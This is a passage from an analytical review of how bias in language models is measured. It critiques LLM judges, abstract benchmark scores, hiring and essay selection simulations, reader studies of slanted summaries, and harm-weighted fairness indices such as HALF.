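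Even 90% agreement is weak evidence that a judge can detect stereotypes when they are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 1 in 1,000 responses contained a harmful stereotype related to the user's name. At that rate, a judge that always answered "no stereotype" would be right 99.9% of the time. Validation therefore needs to use a sample with plenty of harmful responses and report separately the share of harmful responses the judge catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags.

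Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses contain a stereotype. A judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful responses and 999 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. If the two error rates are known, one can correct for them:

True rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (share of harmful responses caught − false positive rate)

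The corrected harm rate is (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%. If the auditor had estimated the judge's false positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, it would have been 0.2%. When harms are this rare, small errors in validating the judge matter as much as the model's behaviour. A judge that wrongly flags more answers to Black users than to white users can also create a gap between the two groups, just as a skewed classifier can.

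### What a low average rate conceals

A bias rate depends on which responses are in the denominator. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most requests to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of requests were political, and all the biased responses were to those requests, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. If only 0.1% of requests were political, 10% of political responses would be biased. An overall rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased responses per billion.

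OpenAI also ran a test with about 500 questions on 100 political topics, worded from different political positions. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. These results are more informative about how a model handles a contested subject than the rate over all traffic.

Anthropic's November 2025 test gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposing sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two responses were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of the pairs and GPT-5 in 89%. These figures imply problems in 6% and 11% of the pairs, hundreds of times OpenAI's 0.01%, but they don't contradict OpenAI's figure, which is a share of all requests, political or not.

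An average across tasks can also hide a high rate of bias on some of them. In the study of users' names, the rate of harmful stereotypes was about 1 in 1,000 overall but reached about 1 in 100 for some tasks with older models. Stories and other long, open-ended answers had more stereotypes than short factual ones. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise case notes would need the rate for that task, broken down by patient group.

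Companies' reports on their models rarely go into that much detail. Vladimirova and colleagues found that the GPT-5 report mentions a test on BBQ, the Gemini 3 Pro model card focuses on safety and review processes, and the DeepSeek 3 report contains little or no explicit discussion of bias. All three models have since been replaced, but the reports show how little a buyer could learn from them about a model's fairness for a particular use.

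### Bias in the reasoning before an answer

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and some researchers look for bias in that reasoning. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) measured how much reasoning a model needed to follow a stereotyped rule and its opposite.

The method adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people are slower when the categories go against a common association, such as when they press the same key for women and careers. Lee and Lai told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", or the other way round. The model then sorted one name, such as Steve, and Lee and Lai counted the tokens in its reasoning. They ran ten tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the request.

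In most of the tests, four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B) used more reasoning for the rule that went against the association. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average. The effect was significant in nine of its ten tests, ranging from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1's effects were smaller, ranging from 0.12 to 0.72.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in the tests on race and gender, using more reasoning for the stereotyped rule. It discussed bias in its reasoning far more often than the other models did, and it identified the test by name in 16% of its responses. Lee and Lai attribute the reversal to the model's safety training, but they found that the content of the reasoning did not explain the differences in length.

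There is strong evidence that models process the two rules differently, but it is less clear whether the difference is a bias against people. All five models also used more reasoning tokens to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant, so the token count seems to reflect how unusual a pairing is, whatever the subject. The study didn't test whether a model that reasons longer about women and careers treats women worse. If the longer reasoning produces the same summary, it doesn't affect the reader, except perhaps by adding a delay.

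Refusals complicate the result because Lee and Lai left them out of their main analysis. Claude refused 21% of the requests and o3-mini refused 6%, nearly all of them in the tests on race. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals were for requests using the counter-stereotyped rule, while 84% of Claude's were for requests using the stereotyped one. Including refusals would have raised o3-mini's effects in the three race tests from 0.64–0.72 standard deviations to 0.78–0.82.

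Other researchers measure associations in the answers instead. In a word association test, a model assigns each word on a list to one of two names. The score is the share of words in the first category that the model matched with the stereotyped name, plus the same share for the second category, minus 1. If a model gives 8 of 10 career words to Ben and 7 of 10 family words to Julia, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no association.

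Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning lowers this score. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning, using 50 runs per stereotype, and reports a reduction only in some cases. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found no significant reduction from step-by-step reasoning. The average score for race was 0.61. Evaluators should therefore state whether reasoning was on and not assume that a reasoning model is fairer.

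### Proposals for validation and disclosure

Researchers who use language models to measure things often skip most of these checks. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model as a measuring instrument, for 50 tasks in total. For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation. For 28 of the other 42, they reported only one kind, usually a comparison with human labels.

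The comparison with human labels can be weak. One paper checked labels on 50 of 68,000 posts, and several didn't report whether the human labellers agreed with each other. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. A prompt that asks whether a post is "offensive" without defining the word leaves the definition to the model.

Desai, Card and Jacobs recommend combining several kinds of evidence. For a score of bias in summaries, researchers could compare the judge's labels with those of people who know the subject, check that the score rises when someone deliberately biases the summaries, and test whether it predicts readers' decisions. Steen and Markert did the second check by telling a model to focus on women. Few studies attempt the third, which is the most demanding.

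Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card that would cover several of these sources of error, including the randomness settings, the number of outputs per prompt, the uncertainty of each result and the choice of human raters. It would also state whether the developer tested the bare model or the product with its filters. Gan and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to report the task, role, perspective, tone and wording of their prompts.

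Vladimirova and colleagues say that such a card would be less urgent if large studies showed that conclusions were stable across prompts and scorers, and that refusals did not disadvantage particular groups. The results on prompts are mixed so far. Rewording a question mostly preserved the ranking of models, but changing the task reversed the order of a third of the pairs. The case for disclosing sample sizes is stronger, because a reader who knows that a neutrality score of 0.15 came from 30 texts per occupation can work out that a balanced model would have scored about the same.

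## Do bias scores predict what happens to people?

A clinic that picks the model with the lowest bias score presumably expects that model to treat its patients more fairly. That will happen only if the score predicts what the model writes for the clinic and the writing affects what the staff decide. Researchers have compared bias scores with text from realistic tasks and with simulated decisions, and a few have tested how readers respond to altered summaries. None of these studies tested whether a model's bias score predicts what happens to patients.

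### Intrinsic metrics and application bias

Researchers first asked this question about embeddings. They called a metric intrinsic if it measured bias in the model itself, and extrinsic if it measured bias in a task the model performed. Lum and colleagues trace the distinction to a 2020 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias*. That paper compared scores on the Word Embedding Association Test, in English and Spanish, with bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to and in detecting hate speech, and found that the scores did not correlate with bias in these tasks.

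The meaning of "intrinsic" shifted as models changed. Cao and colleagues, who tested 19 models in 2022, used it for tests of the probabilities a model assigns to words, although those probabilities determine what the model writes. Others used it for any test run before fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a model for a particular task.

In one of the fine-tuning studies, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested whether a base model could state a person's nationality from the name alone. They then fine-tuned the model to summarise and gave it biographies with the names swapped. For example, they counted a hallucination if a French person's biography was given the name Naoki Tsukahara and the summary said that Tsukahara was from Japan. Lum and colleagues conclude that this literature largely found intrinsic metrics of little use for predicting bias in applications.

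### An abstract test and three realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues then compared a standard test with the bedtime stories, user personas and language exercises described earlier. The standard test gives a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". It adds up the probabilities that the next word is one of 11 male words, such as "he" or "boys", and does the same for 11 female words. Lum and colleagues rescaled the two sums to add up to 1, then computed neutrality, skew and stereotype over 40 occupations, as they did for the longer texts.

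They tested nine models but could not get word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the comparison covers three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The table shows how closely the ranking of these seven models on the standard test matched their ranking on each realistic task. A value of 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse ranking.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
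|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The standard test correctly identified the least biased of the three Llama models in three of the nine combinations of metric and task, which is what guessing would achieve. It never correctly identified the least biased of all seven models.

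With so few models, this is weak evidence that the standard test is useless. A rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Random picks would also have been wrong all nine times in about a quarter of such experiments, if the nine picks were independent. The results do support the paper's more careful conclusion that nobody has yet shown these benchmarks to be reliable stand-ins for bias in real use.

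The way the least biased model was chosen is also questionable. For skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues treated the lowest score as the least biased, even when it was negative, so a model that made every nurse male and every engineer female would rank as less biased than a model with an even split.

Lum and colleagues go further and argue that even extrinsic tests fail to predict realistic use. Their evidence is indirect because their standard test uses word probabilities, which Cao and colleagues had classed as intrinsic. Lum and colleagues consider the boundary blurred, since having the model complete the sentence many times could produce the same numbers. An earlier version of the study took its stereotype score from a different test, in which the model identified whom a pronoun referred to. In that version, the abstract tests identified the right Llama model in two of nine cases.

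The result doesn't seem to depend on one particular wording. Lum and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Llama models with ten versions of the standard prompt and ten of each realistic prompt, and the correlations stayed low. Scores varied more between wordings of the standard test than between wordings of any one realistic task.

Scores on the realistic tasks hardly correlated with one another either. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that writes balanced bedtime stories will also write balanced summaries of trials. Lum and colleagues warn language teachers not to choose a model based on the exercises in the study. They call their approach RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects", but acknowledge that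 they tested only realistic use, because nobody measured how the stories affected children.

### From ratings to places

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether bias metrics predict who gets selected. Ten open models, with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters, judged résumés for four real job advertisements and graded English essays. GPT-3.5 wrote the résumés, and each carried a name that signalled one of eight combinations of gender and race. The essays came from native speakers and from learners in ten countries. The researchers then simulated many rounds of selection in which the highest-scoring candidates got the places, and correlated each metric with the resulting gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity.

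| Metric | Résumés, demographic parity | Résumés, equal opportunity | Essays, demographic parity | Essays, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The gap between groups' mean scores predicted selection well for essays but not at all for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the distribution of scores explains the difference. Essay scores were spread fairly symmetrically, while most résumés scored high and a few scored very low. Those few low scores reduce a group's average without changing who ranks highest.

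Suppose three candidates from group A score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and three from group B each score 0.8. Group B has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.63, but if the two highest scorers are selected, both come from group A.

The rank-biserial correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. It compares every candidate from A with every candidate from B:

Rank-biserial correlation = f − u

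Here f is the share of pairs in which the candidate from A scores higher, and u is the share in which the candidate from B does. Ties count towards neither. The result runs from −1, where B wins every pair, to 1, where A wins every pair. In the example, A wins six of the nine pairs and B wins three, so the value is 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33, which correctly shows that the scores favour A.

It can also be wrong. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in group A, and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 in group B. Both averages are 0.63, so the mean score gap is 0. Group A wins three pairs, group B wins four, and two are ties, so the rank-biserial correlation is 3/9 − 4/9 = −0.11, a slight advantage for B. As with the eight patients earlier, the outcome depends on the number of places:

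| Places | Selected from A | Selected from B | Demographic parity gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |

If there is only one place, it goes to the group that the rank-biserial correlation shows at a disadvantage. An auditor who has the scores and knows the number of places can calculate the selection gap directly, as Cyberey and colleagues did to check the metrics. The rank-biserial correlation is useful mainly when the number of places is unknown, and even then the auditor could report the gap for several plausible numbers.

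The simulation selects candidates by ranking the model's scores, and the rank-biserial correlation summarises the same ranking, so the two should agree closely. The high correlations are therefore less impressive than they look. The other metrics' failure is more informative. When Cyberey and colleagues used these metrics to rank the ten models by fairness on résumés, the rankings often placed more biased models above less biased ones. All three metrics also understated the disadvantage of white women compared with white men.

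No person made any of these selections. A recruiter might correct the model's ranking or follow it blindly, so adding a human doesn't guarantee a fairer result. Cyberey and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on a model's predictions in unfamiliar subjects. They also cite experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed people's decisions and widened racial disparities.

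The experiment also used scores, while a summary gives the reader only text. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (2025), a study of hiring tools that summarise and retrieve résumés, notes that little work exists on allocational harm from generated text, because the effect of a summary is harder to determine than that of a classification. Its later version, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), found notable biases, especially in retrieval, the step that finds résumés for an employer, where an applicant who is left out loses the job even if the summaries are fair.

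### Readers of altered summaries

Readers act on the slant of a summary, at least when shopping. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then tested whether a change in tone affected what people would buy.

Their score is the share of summaries whose sentiment differs from that of the source:

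Framing change = summaries with a different label from their source / all summaries

The labels are positive, neutral and negative, and GPT-4o mini assigned them. Averaged over all the models, 26.42% of summaries had a different label.

In the experiment, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Alessa and colleagues explain in their reply to peer reviewers that the reviews were neutral or negative and the summaries wrongly positive. Participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading a summary and about 52% of the time after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary. The paper describes participants as "32% more likely" to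 choose the product after reading a summary, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

This is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a decision. It is weaker evidence about the typical summary, because the experiment's kind of distortion is uncommon. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the first version of the paper, breaks the changes down by direction. Only about 4% of the summaries of product reviews turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, as in the experiment. Another 3% to 7% turned a negative review into a neutral one. Models toned down praise more often. Three of the four turned a positive review into a neutral one in 6% to 7% of summaries, and the fourth did so in 21%. If every wrongly positive summary raised purchases by 32 points, and 4% of summaries were wrongly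 positive, purchases would rise by about 1.3 points overall. Toned-down criticism would presumably add to that, and toned-down praise would offset some of it. The framing score counts all these changes alike, so it can't predict whether sales will rise or fall.

Errors by the scorer, GPT-4o mini, could account for much of the framing score on reviews. Its labels matched the customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of pairs with no real change would get different labels. Three of the four models in the first version had framing scores of 14.5% to 16.0%. The errors are probably not random, since an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary, so they likely affect fewer than 15% of these pairs. Scorer errors are a weaker explanation for the scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, two newer models added later, which were 26.5% and 27.8%.

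A peer reviewer also pointed out that a change of tone can be reasonable editing, and that without human-written summaries to compare, nobody can tell whether the models do worse than people. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the writer's opinion, and that companies use models at a scale that human summarisers could not match. When the reviewer asked how much distortion it takes to affect a decision, the researchers agreed that this is unknown.

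The two groups of readers saw texts that differed in length as well as tone, because the original reviews were among the longest in the collection, averaging about 2,200 tokens. A third group reading short, accurate summaries would show how much of the effect comes from tone.

The experiment tested whether readers respond to the wording of a summary, which Rickman had to assume in the study of care notes. It did not test fairness, because it did not compare groups of people described in the texts. It is uncertain whether a care manager would respond as strongly as a shopper, because the manager has training and other information but also many more files to get through.

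### How broadly readers take a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee's audit counted a summary as overgeneralised if, for example, it changed "lowered the risk" to "lowers the risk". *Generics in science communication* tested whether readers notice the difference. It surveyed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, and asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions 50 times each.

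Each respondent read 18 one-sentence findings. Six were generic statements, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Respondents rated each finding on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to follow it up, for instance by sharing it or using it in their own thinking.

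On average, respondents rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generic ones for how widely they applied, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. This supports the audit's choice of markers, since readers take a generic claim to cover more people. Respondents found the past-tense versions slightly more credible than the generic ones (by 0.05 points) and the hedged versions less credible (by 0.14).

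Different readers took the same generic claim differently. These are the gaps from laypeople's ratings:

| Respondents | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Switching to the past tense also lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a claim applied by 0.49 points more than it lowered laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' ratings by 0.24 points more. Laypeople therefore infer less from a summary's tense than specialists do. Making a model write in the past tense would improve its audit score, but laypeople, who most need the warning about a claim's scope, would be less likely to notice it.

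The survey also asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the human respondents, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic form. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic form in 52% of its runs, in one case because hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", so not all models have this preference for the generic form. The preference might help explain why some models write so many generic claims, although choosing a wording in a survey is a different task from writing a summary.

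The study collected ratings and did not observe what anyone did next. Most of the laypeople had a university degree, so the general public might differ more from the experts. Fifty runs of one chatbot are not comparable to 50 people, because the runs all come from the same model. Each version of a claim named the same population, so the study can't show how readers react when a summary leaves out who took part.

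### Who sets the weights

Even if every score predicted some harm, the harms would differ in severity. *HALF* therefore combines 12 fairness tests into one figure and gives more weight to uses where bias could do more damage. Medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1. With s as a model's fairness on a test, from 0 to 1, and w as the weight of that test,

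HALF score = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

The weights of the 12 tests add up to 27, so the single test on summaries determines less than 4% of the score. The paper justifies this low weight on the grounds that readers of news usually have other sources and understand the system's limits. That is much less true of a doctor reading a model's summary of a trial. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with translation, and would move it to the severe group if the text were medical.

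The choice of weights can reverse which of two models a buyer should prefer. Claude 4 had the best HALF score of the eight models, 60.7, and Llama 3B came sixth with 44.2. On the test of news summaries alone, Llama 3B came first with 0.75 and Claude 4 sixth with 0.43. The second ranking is more relevant to a buyer who wants to summarise news, but that test covers only gender in news articles and is no guide to clinical summaries.

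The table in *HALF* doesn't support its further claim that weighting by harm substantially changes the ranking of models. The paper reports unweighted scores of 76.3 for Claude 4 and 60.3 for GPT-4.1, but the plain averages of each model's 12 printed results are 60.9 and 48.6. Compared with a ranking of all eight models by plain averages, the weighted ranking swaps only two pairs of neighbours: o4-mini with GPT-4.1 mini, and Llama 1B with Llama 8B.

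Before averaging, the researchers put every test on a scale from 0 to 1, a less visible choice that probably matters as much as the weights. An improvement of 0.1 in the gap between groups on a medical exam counts exactly three times as much as an improvement of 0.1 in the tone of a chatbot's answers, but no evidence about patients or users establishes that ratio. Refusals complicate the scale further. Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in one mental health test, often when the prompts mentioned a minor or a teenager, and the empty answers counted as low fairness. A refusal can harm a teenager who needs help, but in a different way from a wrong assessment.

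The weights also don't account for how many people each use affects. Suppose a bias in recruitment does three times as much damage per person as a bias in news summaries, but the summaries reach a thousand times as many people. The summaries could then do far more harm in total.

The researchers chose the weights themselves, using regulations as a guide, and are open about the value judgments involved. They say hospitals, schools, platforms and regulators could reasonably choose different weights, and they invite users to recalculate the score. That is sensible, but everyone on their list runs or oversees a system. The list leaves out patients and job applicants, who bear the harm, and a hospital could choose weights that favor the model it has already bought. *HALF* publishes the 12 results separately, which at least lets other people check a recalculated score.

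### The case for standard metrics

A clear advantage of standard metrics is their low cost. The test that Lum and colleagues criticise needs 40 short prompts per model and has no sampling error, because it uses the model's probabilities directly. Their three realistic tasks took 3,600 texts for each Llama model. An experiment with doctors would cost far more and take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

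A fixed test is also easy to repeat, so a developer can run it on every version of a summariser. If the gap between groups suddenly doubles, the change is worth investigating, even if nobody knows how the score relates to harm. Lum and colleagues compared different models, not successive versions of one product, so their results aren't evidence against this use. But a better score doesn't prove that a model is less biased, although the study says Google and Anthropic presented improvements on BBQ that way. Because scores on the abstract test varied so much with the wording, a test used to compare versions should include many prompts.

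Simple metrics sometimes predict outcomes well. For essays, the mean score gap correlated at 0.89 with the selection gap. An auditor who first checked that the scores had no long tail would have had some reason to trust the mean gap. Lum and colleagues also cite research showing that longer prompts can miss abilities that appear in a model's word probabilities. They accept that abstract tests may work better for other kinds of bias than they did for gender and occupation.

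The studies that criticize bias scores also rest on narrow evidence. Lum and colleagues compared seven models from two families, all now several generations old, and treated gender as binary. Cyberey and colleagues used two tasks and ten open models from 2024 or earlier. The shopping experiment had 70 participants and tested mostly small models. Results for current models may differ in either direction, and finding out would require repeating the comparisons. Still, it is reasonable to expect people who sell or rely on a score to show that it predicts something.

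### Harms that nobody has measured

None of the studies described so far measured whether patients received worse care because of a biased summary, such as one that described a woman's illnesses in less detail or left out that a trial covered only adults. The studies of job applications used other models or a simulation in place of the employer.

The effects of representational harm are just as unclear. One summary that calls a woman independent "despite her limitations" may do little, but a social worker could read hundreds like it. No cited study tested whether reading such summaries changes what people believe about women, or recorded how the people in the case notes felt about the descriptions. The experiments on reference lists show which papers a model leaves out, but not whether their authors lose citations, grants or jobs as a result.

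Some of this would be fairly easy to test. Rickman's method produces pairs of summaries from notes that differ only in the person's gender. Researchers could give each care manager one summary from each pair, chosen at random, and record how many hours of care the manager would approve. To test whether a metric predicts harm, they would repeat this with summaries from several models and check whether the models with the worst scores also produced the largest gaps in hours between men and women.
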